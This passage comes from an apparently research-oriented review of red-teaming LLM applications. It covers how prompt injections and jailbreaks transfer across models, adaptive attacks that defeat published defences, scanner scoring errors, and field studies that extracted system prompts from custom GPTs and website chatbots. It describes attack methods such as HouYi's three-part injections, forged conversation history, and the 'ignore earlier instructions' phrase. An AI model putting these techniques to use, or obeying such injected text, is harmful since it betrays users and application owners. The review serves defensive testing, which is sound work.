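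Whether an attack carries over can depend as much on the tasks as on the model. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write injections against GPT-5-nano, then tested those injections on other models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the injections succeeded 1.7% of the time when one attacker's goal was combined with 16 banking tasks, but 55.8% of the time across eight pairs of user tasks and attacker's goals drawn from all four AgentDojo domains. Eight pairs is a very small sample, and in those runs the agent completed the user's own task only 6.7% of the time, down from 50% without an attack, so a real user would probably have noticed something wrong. Even so, the gap between the two results suggests that a claim that an attack "transfers to Gemini" means little without a description of the tasks.

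High transfer rates in other work can come from the choice of targets. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed direct injections on surrogates, models that stand in for the target and whose internal workings the attacker can read. They report an average success rate of 49.6% across five models. Four were open models with seven or eight billion parameters, including the surrogates, and the fifth was GPT-4o-mini. The result shows that attacks carry over between fairly weak models, so it doesn't conflict with the failure of Qwen strings on GPT-5.

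### Attacks from strong models carry further

Most of these studies started from one or two source models, but a public competition supplied attacks on 13. In the competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios with agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The security firm Gray Swan ran the competition with sponsorship from several AI developers. Anthropic proposed it and also made the model with the lowest attack success rate, but participants couldn't see which model they were attacking.

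The researchers then ran each of 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks usually carried over from stronger models to weaker ones, but rarely from weaker to stronger. The 44 attacks in the sample that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, succeeded in 25% to 64% of attempts on the more vulnerable models, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0% on Opus 4.5.

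This asymmetry explains much of the disagreement between the other studies. Hofer and colleagues took strings from a small open model and tried them on some of the strongest models available, which is the hardest direction. AgentVigil's best transfer results on AgentDojo came from moving prompts to GPT-4o-mini, and Li and colleagues tested transfer only between small models.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on strong models exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Selection could also explain why these attacks carry over, even if they exploit the same kind of weakness as other attacks. An attack that gets past the most resistant model has passed a harder test, so it is likely to work well on other models too. Under either explanation, an attack library should include attacks that have worked on strong models.

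Such attacks are hard to find. Participants needed about 200 attempts for each success on Opus 4.5, a success rate of 0.5%, compared with about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To prevent misuse, the researchers withheld most of the successful attacks and released only 95 that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Anyone who runs the public set against one of those closed models should therefore expect it to resist nearly all of the attacks. Other published attack lists may also lean towards attacks that no longer threaten the strongest models, since those are the safest to publish.

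The competition also produced some attack text that was nearly model-agnostic. One participant succeeded with 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The count includes only successes, so it doesn't show how often the same template failed.

Attacks carried over less well between types of application. The researchers ranked techniques by success rate for each of the three types of agent, and only one technique appeared in the top three for more than one type. A list of techniques that works well on email agents may therefore be a poor test of Tarnwick's coding agent, whichever model it uses.

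Some attacks that appear not to transfer fail only by chance. When the researchers reran attacks on the same model they had originally broken, many failed. For the Claude and GPT models, reruns succeeded at least half the time, a rate similar to that of Opus attacks on other models. Each attack ran only once per model in this experiment, so a single failure is weak evidence that a stored attack doesn't work on a model.

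### When the tester doesn't know the defences

A change of model can stop an attack from carrying over, and so can an application's filters and other safeguards, which the tester may not know about. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes UniAttack, which tries to deal with this by combining several techniques in one message. It starts from at least three known jailbreak methods, chosen to work against different layers of defence: input filters, the model's safety training, and output checks. An auxiliary model reduces each method to a one-sentence instruction, which must keep at least half of the original's success rate. It then combines the instructions into a template and rewrites the template until it beats every method that went into it.

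UniAttack's finished templates succeeded on an average of 87.17% of attempts against eight commercial models, most of which are now old. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet they succeeded on 35.57%, while the best of four rival methods reached 2.11%. When the researchers added several layers of safeguards to Llama 3, UniAttack's success rate fell from 98.07% to 59.61%, while the rate for a method based only on encoding the request fell from 92.88% to 1.34%. A static suite of encoded requests would therefore have made the protected model look almost perfectly safe.

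These results concern jailbreaks. A template that is good at overcoming refusals may not help with an injection against an agent, which has to trigger a particular action with the right details. Wang, Li and colleagues used a classifier and a judge model to decide which replies were harmful, and had no equivalent of AgentDojo's check on the environment. According to their description, the one-sentence instructions passed a test on the target model, so some of the success may come from fitting the attack to each target. A tester who sent a finished template to an unfamiliar application wouldn't get that benefit.

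In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attacks all run in a loop that proposes attacks, scores them, selects the best and updates the method for proposing more. The researchers chose a version of this loop for each defence, such as reinforcement learning or a search in which a model rewrites the most promising attacks, and gave it plenty of computing power.

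The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences change the prompt. One marks off trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after any outside data. AgentDojo's static injections succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

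MELON, a defence for agents, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls. A general-purpose search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time when the researchers included a description of how MELON works. The search found most of what a tailored attack could find in this case, which is encouraging for anyone who has to test an application without seeing its design.

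Results for a single defence can vary greatly with the effort put into the attack. Meta SecAlign is a model trained to resist prompt injection. When Chen and colleagues tested it on difficult AgentDojo tasks, five of six handcrafted templates never worked and the sixth worked 3.12% of the time, while their own trained attacker succeeded 21.88% of the time. Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate against it on AgentDojo. The two teams used different tasks, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between 3.12% and 96% is too large to plausibly come from the tasks rather than the attacks.

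### Reusing the search

These experiments suggest that a search procedure carries over to new models better than any string it produces. In the main experiment by Hofer and colleagues, GCG strings from open models succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-5. TAP, run afresh against GPT-5, succeeded on up to 30% of the task pairs. The comparison is imperfect because TAP also beat GCG on the small model, and nobody tested the injections TAP found on Qwen against GPT-5. But the results of Nasr and colleagues support the same conclusion, since one basic loop defeated defences that had stopped fixed lists of attacks.

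Search also doesn't require white-box access. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's calculations with random token swaps, the success rate on Qwen3-4B was about 33%, compared with about 25% for the original. TAP, which doesn't use the weights, did better still. Tarnwick would therefore lose little by using the same query-only method on both its hosted chatbot and the document assistant, whose weights it holds.

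The computing time is manageable. On a high-end graphics processor, a TAP search took about 0.6 hours for one pair and about 2.4 hours for a reusable injection. The same searches took 1.5 and 21.9 hours with GCG. Searching all 80 pairs separately with TAP would take 48 hours for one round, so the reusable version saves 95% of the time. A company with 40 applications could run one reusable TAP search on each application whenever its model changed. If every model changed once a year, the searches would take about 96 hours of computing a year, and the company would also have to pay for the attacker and judge models. Someone would still have to supply training tasks and attacker goals for each application.

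However, an attack search is harder to compare across targets than a fixed attack string, because the search's strength depends on the attacker model. Hofer and colleagues repeated the TAP experiments with GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.

| Target and type of injection | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, single pair | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reusable | 10.7% | 45.2% |
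| GPT-5, single pair | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, reusable | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The stronger attacker made a moderate difference to injections for one pair and a much larger difference to reusable injections, which have to work in many situations. If a testing tool switched its default attacker from the weaker model to the stronger one, an unchanged application could seem to have become more than ten times as vulnerable. Companies that want to compare results over time therefore need to keep the attacker model fixed.

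Attacker models can also refuse to attack. With GPT-5-mini and the original instructions, about 47% of the outcomes the researchers examined were empty injections or refusals. Some injections warned the target that they were malicious. The share fell to about 23% after the researchers rewrote the instructions to describe the work as a security assessment and added a scoring penalty for refusals. A tool that doesn't check for empty injections will count each one as a successful defence.

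The judge that guides the search introduces another error. In the experiments by Hofer and colleagues, it never missed a successful attack, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successful on Qwen3-4B had worked, and 29.4% on GPT-5. The judge read only the agent's first response and gave credit for apparent intentions. This didn't affect the published success rates, which came from AgentDojo's check on the environment. A company's tool that reported the judge's verdicts instead would have given a success rate on GPT-5 about 3.4 times the true one (1 ÷ 0.294).

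Finally, each search needs feedback that some applications don't provide. TAP's attacker received the agent's reply and tool calls after every attempt, but Tarnwick can't see its HR assistant's tool calls. AgentVigil needs feedback only on whether the attack succeeded, which a tester can sometimes find out from outside, for example by looking in the inbox where the stolen data should arrive. The method of Chen and colleagues also works with this feedback alone. When two injections both fail, it uses another model to pick the one that came closer, so the search has something to improve on. These two methods fit more applications, but the tester still has to find an observable sign of success in each.

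### What a clean result means

Suppose Tarnwick sends 300 injections to its document assistant and none succeeds. The team can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%, because at a 1% rate, 300 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 30 failed attempts, garak's suggested minimum for a probe, the upper limit is nearly 10%. In general, when *n* independent attempts all fail, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

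This limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the 300. If they came from a static suite, it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the assistant's replies. Against the two prompt-based defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, static injections succeeded about 1% of the time and adaptive ones more than 95% of the time on the same benchmark. Both figures were correct, but a company deciding whether its application is safe from determined attackers needs the adaptive one.

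The attempts also have to be independent. Three hundred injections made from 30 templates, with ten small variations each, may behave more like 30 attempts than 300, which would put the limit back at about 10%. Reusable wrappers make this worse, because a single wrapper around 300 different goals tests only one idea about how to fool the agent.

Even an attack success rate below 1% can be too high. An attacker who sends 100 emails, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A test can also easily miss a problem of this size. In the competition, about 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, so a random sample of 300 attempts would have had about a 22% chance of containing only failures (0.995³⁰⁰). Yet participants broke the model in 13 of the 37 scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues included in their main results.

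Some attacks fail because of how the test environment works. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification before acting, and Hofer and colleagues saw GPT-5 do the same. AgentDojo has no user to answer, so the agent stops and the attack fails. Asking first is a defence if the user reads the question carefully, but an office worker in a hurry might say yes, and the test doesn't show what the agent would do next.

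Tarnwick can send the same 300 injections to a model with known weaknesses to check whether a clean result reflects a resistant target or attacks that no longer work. If the injections fail there too, the list is probably useless. If they succeed, the document assistant has at least resisted attacks that work on another model. Tarnwick should then run an automated search for attacks on the assistant itself, with a stated attacker model and number of attempts, and have people attack it as well. On a selection of the defences that Nasr and colleagues studied, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Without the human attackers, the other 31% would have looked like clean results.

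## Controlled experiments: do scanners agree and score correctly

AgentDojo checks the simulated inbox to determine whether an attack worked. Most testing tools can score only the target's reply, so scoring errors make the attack success rate wrong. Researchers have run several tools on the same models to see whether the tools agree, and have given the same replies to several scorers to see which score them correctly.

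### Four tools on four models

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, a Meta suite that mainly tests code written by models. As far as the researchers knew, it was the first hands-on comparison of such tools. They work at Fujitsu, which makes none of the tools. They sent about 5,000 prompts to four models in the second half of 2024 and labelled 1,045 replies by hand. Developers have since updated the tools and released newer models.

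The tools reported these success rates for jailbreaks:

| Tool | Prompts | Command R | Mistral Small | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 59% | 55% | 39% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 18% | 8% | 10% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 47% | 49% | 45% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 30% | 9% | 7% |

On Cohere's Command R model, garak's rate was 73% and PyRIT's was 8%. The tools also differ on which model is weakest. A company choosing between Command R and Mistral Small would pick Mistral Small based on garak's results, but Command R based on PyRIT's.

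Scoring errors explain only a small part of this gap. The researchers put the margin of error for garak's 73% at 17 percentage points, and even 56% would be seven times PyRIT's 8%. Most of the difference must come from the attacks. To compare the tools, the researchers had to sort about 35 attack types into five groups, and the "jailbreak" group included prompt-injection tests from CyberSecEval and inputs padded with control characters from Giskard. PyRIT also left some attacks for the user to set up, so its result partly depends on how the researchers did this.

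Tools can also disagree because they count differently. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, an old model. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes replies very random, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study with the same requests had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for its best jailbreak, which got about 50 tries. Some of the requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

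The hand labels showed scoring errors in all four tools. Garak had the highest error rate in detecting successful attacks, at 37%. On Command R, it reported that 23% of its "context and continuation" attacks (mostly attempts to draw out biased text) had succeeded, with a margin of error of 26 points. Errors are probably more common in ordinary use, because Brokman and colleagues left out every reply where the attack's success was debatable.

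Two of their examples come from Giskard. In the first, a string matcher treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so the tool recorded a safe reply when the model had said it was willing to produce unethical content. In the second, the tool used a model to write safety requirements for the target, and the model made up a rule that replies must offer users a way to report problems. When the target refused to explain how to break into a school's computers, the judge marked the refusal as a failure because it offered no way to report problems, even though the tester had described the assistant as working without outside mechanisms. A tool that writes its own rules for 40 applications will presumably make more mistakes like this, and someone has to read the rules to catch them.

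The researchers recommend garak, a broad ready-made suite, to large corporations that use LLMs for many purposes, such as HR, sales and marketing. They advise firms with a single product to choose a tool they can customise. Their data support only part of this advice. garak had the widest range of attacks, with more prompts than the other three tools combined. But the researchers tested bare models, not an HR or sales application, and they didn't measure how long customisation takes.

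A group with 40 applications has 40 sets of rules, so it arguably needs customisation more than a single-product firm does. But nobody has time to customise a tool 40 times, which is a decent reason to start with a ready-made suite such as garak. That doesn't show that garak would find the flaws that matter in each application.

### Changing only the scorer

The Fujitsu group later studied garak again, using version 0.13.2. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of its attack categories on three models, including GPT-5-mini. They scored every reply twice, once with garak's default scorer and once with Grok-4.1 as a judge. Since the attacks and replies were the same, any difference came from the scoring. The two scorers disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six.

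To find out which scorer was right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge the replies in those 22 categories independently. Grok-4.1 agreed with it 89% of the time and garak's default scorers 72% of the time. The averages hide large differences:

| Attack category | garak's default scorer | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2% | 94% |
| Malware generation | 21% | 95% |
| Controversial topics | 51% | 60% |
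| TAP | 82% | 75% |
| Leaks of training data | 88% | 79% |

Reversing every verdict would turn the 2% into 98%, so the default scorer and GPT-5.2 were probably applying opposite definitions of success. Neither scorer did well on controversial topics, which suggests that the category lacks a clear definition of success. Erez and colleagues suggest refining or removing the attack in such cases.

Improving the scoring cost little. Using Grok-4.1 to score every category added $5.25 to a scan that cost a little under $15. Replacing only the scorers where the switch improved accuracy most raised overall accuracy from 72% to about 82% for 15 cents. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements, then fell slightly with further replacements, because garak's own scorers were more accurate in four categories.

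However, "accuracy" here means agreement with GPT-5.2. The first author checked 200 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 93%, which is good but leaves room for error. If language models tend to make the same mistakes, comparing one with another makes both look more accurate than they are.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared scorers with people instead. The replies were 596 that three people each had labelled for HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models. Gao gave them to HarmBench's own trained classifier and to three small open models acting as judges. As with garak's detectors, false alarms lower a scorer's precision and misses lower its recall. The published figures imply that about 270 of the replies, or 45%, were harmful, and from this one can work out the success rate that each scorer would have reported:

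| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The choice of scorer alone can move the result from 3% to 53%. These models are much weaker than the ones a company would probably use today, and Gao didn't tune the judges' instructions. The table still shows why high precision is not enough. Nearly everything Qwen2.5-7B flagged was harmful, but it missed five out of six harmful replies.

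### How equally weak applications get different scores

A scorer that makes the same errors on every target at least gives a fair ranking. The trouble starts when its errors depend on the target. If sensitivity is another name for recall, and the false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the scorer wrongly flags as successes, then

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

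Suppose that 5% of attacks succeed against both Tarnwick's customer chatbot and its document assistant, and that the scorer catches 95% of the successes in each. The chatbot often repeats the customer's request before refusing it, which confuses the scorer, so the false-positive rate is 10% for the chatbot and 2% for the assistant. The tool then reports

- chatbot: 0.95 × 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 14.25%
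- document assistant: 0.95 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.65%

The chatbot looks more than twice as vulnerable, although the two are equally vulnerable. Two thirds of its reported successes are false alarms. When the true success rate is low, nearly all replies come from failed attacks, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are real successes.

Checking that the scorer is equally accurate on both applications doesn't solve this. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the scorer is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are still 60% for the first and 46% for the second, because the scorer's errors are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly misses on the second.

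Scorers' errors differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two scorers often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. In the TAP experiments by Hofer and colleagues, when the judge marked an attack as successful, it was right less often for GPT-5 than for Qwen3-4B.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of human labels, covering 6,642 replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. It tested four safety judges on these replies and found that accuracy depended on the combination of model, attack and topic. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on a larger Gemma model. The paper concludes that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip in this kind of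 testing.

That conclusion is too broad for an ordinary scan. To save labour, the researchers labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any scorer gets right. The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's experiment, but that experiment used replies its makers had collected to validate it. Its accuracy on Tarnwick's chatbot could be anywhere between these results, and measuring it requires labelling some of the chatbot's replies.

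Using several judges instead of one may not help much. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges often all made the same mistake. One judge's accuracy dropped from 54% to 17% on replies that the other three had misjudged. In the garak experiment, a majority vote of three models did slightly worse than Grok-4.1 alone.

Repeated attempts make false alarms a bigger problem. Best-of-N, an attack that sends many slightly altered versions of a request, had the highest reported success rate in one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms. If a scorer wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and the tool tries each request 100 times, it will record at least one false success for about 87% of requests (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), even if the application never produces a harmful reply. Adaptive attacks that stop at the first flagged reply have the same problem.

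However, Erez and colleagues report that uncertainty about the success rate depended mainly on the attack and hardly at all on the model. If so, one correction could work for many targets. But they calculated the uncertainty from an agreement rate for each attack. If that rate pooled all three models, the uncertainty would have been the same for every model, regardless of how the scorer performed on each.

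All of these studies varied the model but not the application. Errors probably vary at least as much between applications, since a system prompt can change the length, tone and language of every reply.

### garak's published error rates

Brokman and colleagues proposed that a scanner should not count as able to detect a class of vulnerability if its scorer falls below a set accuracy. garak's developers now publish figures that could be used to apply such a rule. They rank detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall, and call a score above 0.8 "excellent" and one of 0.2 or less "critical". Detectors that have not been evaluated get no rank. Their sample results file, dated January 2026, lists 38 evaluated detectors. The labels used to calculate these scores come from both people and language models, so some of the errors discussed above may be in the labels too.

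When a detector has at least 50 labelled replies, garak adds a 95% confidence interval to its F1 score. It resamples these replies 10,000 times with replacement, keeping the original numbers of successes and failures. It calculates F1 each time and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In the sample file, an F1 of 0.85 from 100 replies has an interval of 0.78 to 0.91. The interval shows how much the score could vary with the choice of labelled replies, but the detector could score outside it on an application whose replies look different.

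A detector with a good F1 score can also produce a useless success rate. The detector in the sample file catches 90% of successful attacks and has a 25% false-positive rate. These numbers only illustrate the format, but they would put the detector in the "excellent" tier. If the true success rate were 5%, the measured rate would be 0.90 × 5% + 0.25 × 95%, or about 28%. Users should therefore check the file's "hit_recall" and "pass_recall" entries as well as F1. The first is the sensitivity, and 1 minus the second is the false-positive rate. garak's comparison with its reference models doesn't remove the error unless the detector makes the same mistakes on those models as on the target.

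### Correcting the rate with hand-labelled replies

Anyone who knows the scorer's two error rates can turn the equation round:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

The formula dates from a 1978 paper on disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and estimates the error rates from a human-labelled sample.

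Suppose Tarnwick runs 5,000 attacks on each application and someone labels 400 randomly chosen replies from each. Both samples contain 20 successes, of which the scorer caught 19, and 380 failures. The scorer wrongly flagged 38 of the chatbot's failures (10%) and eight of the assistant's (2.1%). The corrected rates are

- chatbot: (14.25 − 10) ÷ (95 − 10) = 5.0%
- document assistant: (6.65 − 2.1) ÷ (95 − 2.1) = 4.9%

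The apparent difference has disappeared. If the team saved work by labelling only the assistant's replies and used the error rates from those labels for both applications, the chatbot's corrected rate would be 13.1%, hardly better than the raw figure. If the team labelled only the chatbot's replies, the assistant's corrected rate would be −3.9%, which is obviously wrong because a rate can't be negative.

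Lee and colleagues show that sharing a sample across models is valid if the scorer's errors depend only on whether the reply is truly a success. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the case where the errors also depend on the model, using exam questions instead of attacks. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those scores with one shared sample put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers, which made the correction's denominator small and magnified every error. Shared correction also failed in mathematics, where the judge was better and the two models were almost equally accurate.

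Each application needs its own labels, at least until the team has shown that the scorer's errors are similar across applications. Fiedler recommends publishing the scorer's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and weakening the claim when the rates differ.

The corrected rate is also less precise than it looks. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a scorer that wrongly flags 30% of negatives, about 200 labels are needed to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. That is too coarse for a true rate of 5%. Fiedler prefers a method called PPI++, which starts from the success rate in the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it:

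estimate = hand-labelled rate + λ × (scorer's rate on all replies − scorer's rate on labelled replies).

The weight λ is larger for a better scorer and falls to zero for a useless one, so a bad scorer can't do much damage. For Tarnwick's two applications, the approximate 95% margins of error are:

| Method | Chatbot | Document assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±3.6 points | ±1.7 points |
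| 400 hand labels, ignoring the scorer | ±2.1 points | ±2.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.8 points | ±1.3 points |

For the chatbot, the correction formula does worse than using the 400 labels alone, without the scorer's 5,000 verdicts. PPI++ does better than both, although in Fiedler's biology test its estimate of Gemma's lead, about 14 points, was too high.

Labelling 400 replies for each of 40 applications means reading 16,000 replies, which takes about 267 hours at a minute each, and a change of model can alter the error rates again. Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the scorer's precision instead, which takes less labelling because the team reads only flagged replies. If the team reads 100 flagged replies from the chatbot and finds 33 real successes, the corrected rate is 14.25% × 0.33, or 4.7%, with a margin of about 1.4 points. Reading 100 flagged replies for each of the 40 applications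 takes about 67 hours.

Checking only the flagged replies can't find successes that the scorer missed. If the scorer detects 95% of successes, the corrected rate will be only slightly too low, but with a judge like Qwen2.5-7B it would be about a sixth of the true rate. The team can check for this by giving the scorer some replies known to be harmful, written in the style of each application. For attacks that aim to reveal a planted secret or send a message to an invented address, false alarms should be rare enough that the team can read every flagged reply and spend the rest of its time looking for misses.

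## Observation of deployed applications

Nearly all the experiments described so far used bare models or simulated offices. Some researchers have instead run one method against many live applications, which directly tests whether the method is application-agnostic. They worked without access to logs or system prompts, much as Tarnwick would have to with its HR assistant.

### HouYi and 36 applications

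Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) carried out an early study of this kind, *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*. They began with ten commercial applications from Supertools, an online directory of LLM products, and tried three kinds of injection that were well known at the time: adding a command to the input, using characters such as line breaks to split the prompt, and telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. All three failed on seven of the applications. Two chatbots answered the researchers' questions, but they were designed to answer questions. A web-design assistant produced a page containing the phrase the researchers had asked for, which was arguably also within its intended use.

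Liu and colleagues found three reasons why the attacks failed. Some applications treated the input as material to analyse rather than as a request. A decision-making assistant, for example, rephrased the user's input, which removed the special characters, and then listed the pros and cons of the attack. Other applications displayed only answers in a fixed format, so they did not show the manipulated answer. Others worked in several steps with time limits, and the manipulated answer took too long.

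The researchers' own method, HouYi, first sends the application example questions from its documentation. A language model uses the answers to infer the application's purpose, the kind of input it expects and any format it follows. HouYi then writes an attack in three parts. The first looks like normal input. The second separates the attacker's request from the application's instructions, for instance by switching to another language. The third contains the request, worded to suit the expected format. A model judges the reply. After a failure HouYi changes the first two parts, and after a success it keeps them and tries a different request.

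For the main test, the researchers added 26 applications from the same directory, choosing ones that used an LLM and had no waiting list. HouYi achieved at least one of its five goals on 31 of the 36 applications, including eight of the original ten. It wrote different text for each application, so only the procedure was reused, as with the automated searches in the laboratory. The researchers also had to extract each application's interface by hand before HouYi could use it.

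The figure of 31 depends on a broad definition of failure. Thirteen applications revealed their system prompts. The other goals included getting the application to write a sorting program, but a general chatbot might do that for anyone who asked, and the researchers had dismissed similar results in their first test for that reason. The firmest findings are the ten that vendors confirmed, including one for Notion, a note-taking service with over 20 million users. Of the five applications that resisted, three used specialised models, one heavily processed the model's output before displaying it, and one combined an LLM with a speech model. These results describe products and models from 2023.

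### Thousands of assistants, few interfaces

Later studies covered many more applications, and four of them measured whether an application would reveal its system prompt. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) and *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) report attacks on custom GPTs, which are assistants that people build on OpenAI's models and publish in its GPT Store. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on assistants from six platforms, including the GPT Store and platforms run by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) covers chatbots that website owners had added with plugins.

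| Study | Applications | Method | Revealed their system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 96 top-ranked custom GPTs | One basic request | 80.2% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | About 4,650 custom GPTs | Fixed prompt sent by an automated browser | 92.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,200 assistants on six platforms | Published attacks, ten times each | 81.0% to 93.5%, depending on the platform |
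| Kaya and colleagues | 300 websites using one plugin | Plain request | 1% |
| Kaya and colleagues | The same 300 websites | Forged conversation history | 73% |

The plain request worked much better in the GPT Store than on the websites, seemingly in part because the store's assistants are alike. OpenAI's builder starts each assistant's instructions with the same words, and the request used by Wu and colleagues referred to those words. All the assistants also share one chat page, so a single browser script can reach them all. These studies therefore test whether an attack works across many purposes and system prompts, but provide little evidence about connecting to different interfaces.

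An attack that usually succeeds can still miss flaws. The basic request failed on 19 of the 96 GPTs, and Wu and colleagues then tried 12 further attacks on those. Three older attacks, including telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, failed on all 19. An attack that fills the prompt with many examples of compliance worked on 16, so at least 93 of the 96 GPTs were vulnerable. A tool with only the three older attacks would have found no flaw in any of the 19.

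Ogundoyin and colleagues randomly sampled 16,717 GPTs, of which 1,813 (11%) were missing from the store or inaccessible. They give the number analysed as 14,904, but their results by category add up to only about 4,650, because they tested just 200 GPTs from each of two catch-all categories that hold about 70% of the accessible sample. Weighting each category by its size barely changes the rate for leaked system prompts. Another test asked the GPTs to write a message that tricks someone into giving up a password, and there the same weighting lowers the success rate from the reported 80% to about 63%.

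Some of the results reflect the underlying model more than the applications. A role-play prompt worked on 96.5% of the custom GPTs, but it also worked on GPT-4 itself. When the researchers asked some of the GPTs which model they used, all that answered named GPT-4 or its turbo version. Much of the 96.5% may therefore come from the same weakness in the underlying model, measured repeatedly across thousands of GPTs.

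An outsider also can't compare a leaked prompt with the real one, and the model may have invented it. Yang and colleagues asked the developers they could reach to confirm leaks. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of ten replies agreed in content and two researchers accepted it. This rule excludes most invented prompts, but it also excludes some real leaks. An application that leaked its prompt on half of all attempts would meet the rule only 17% of the time. In their tests of tool misuse, Wu and colleagues required one success in three attempts, which an attack that works half the time would achieve 87.5% of the time.

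The harm from a leaked prompt varies. In the six-platform study, every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, so a competitor could copy it, but only 1.6% contained secrets such as access keys. One travel planner's prompt included the key to a mapping service. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. The other four platforms acknowledged the reports without giving a rating.

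Wu and colleagues also tried to get the assistants to misuse tools, for example by running forbidden code. Typed attacks succeeded at most 75.8% of the time on average, compared with 92.2% for instructions in another program's window and 95.4% for instructions in an uploaded file. The comparison favours the last two methods because the researchers tried the typed variants only on assistants that had already resisted a basic attack. They also told the assistants to follow the instructions in the window or file, which a user would not do in a real indirect injection.

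### Chatbots on ordinary websites

The website chatbots are closer to Tarnwick's situation because they differ in how they connect. Kaya and colleagues searched an archive of web pages for traces of 17 plugins and found them on 10,417 websites. They then checked 200 of the sites by hand, and only 125 had a working chatbot. Thirteen had run out of OpenAI credit, and two depended on a model that the provider had retired. An automated test that didn't check whether each chatbot worked could have counted the 75 broken or missing ones as secure.

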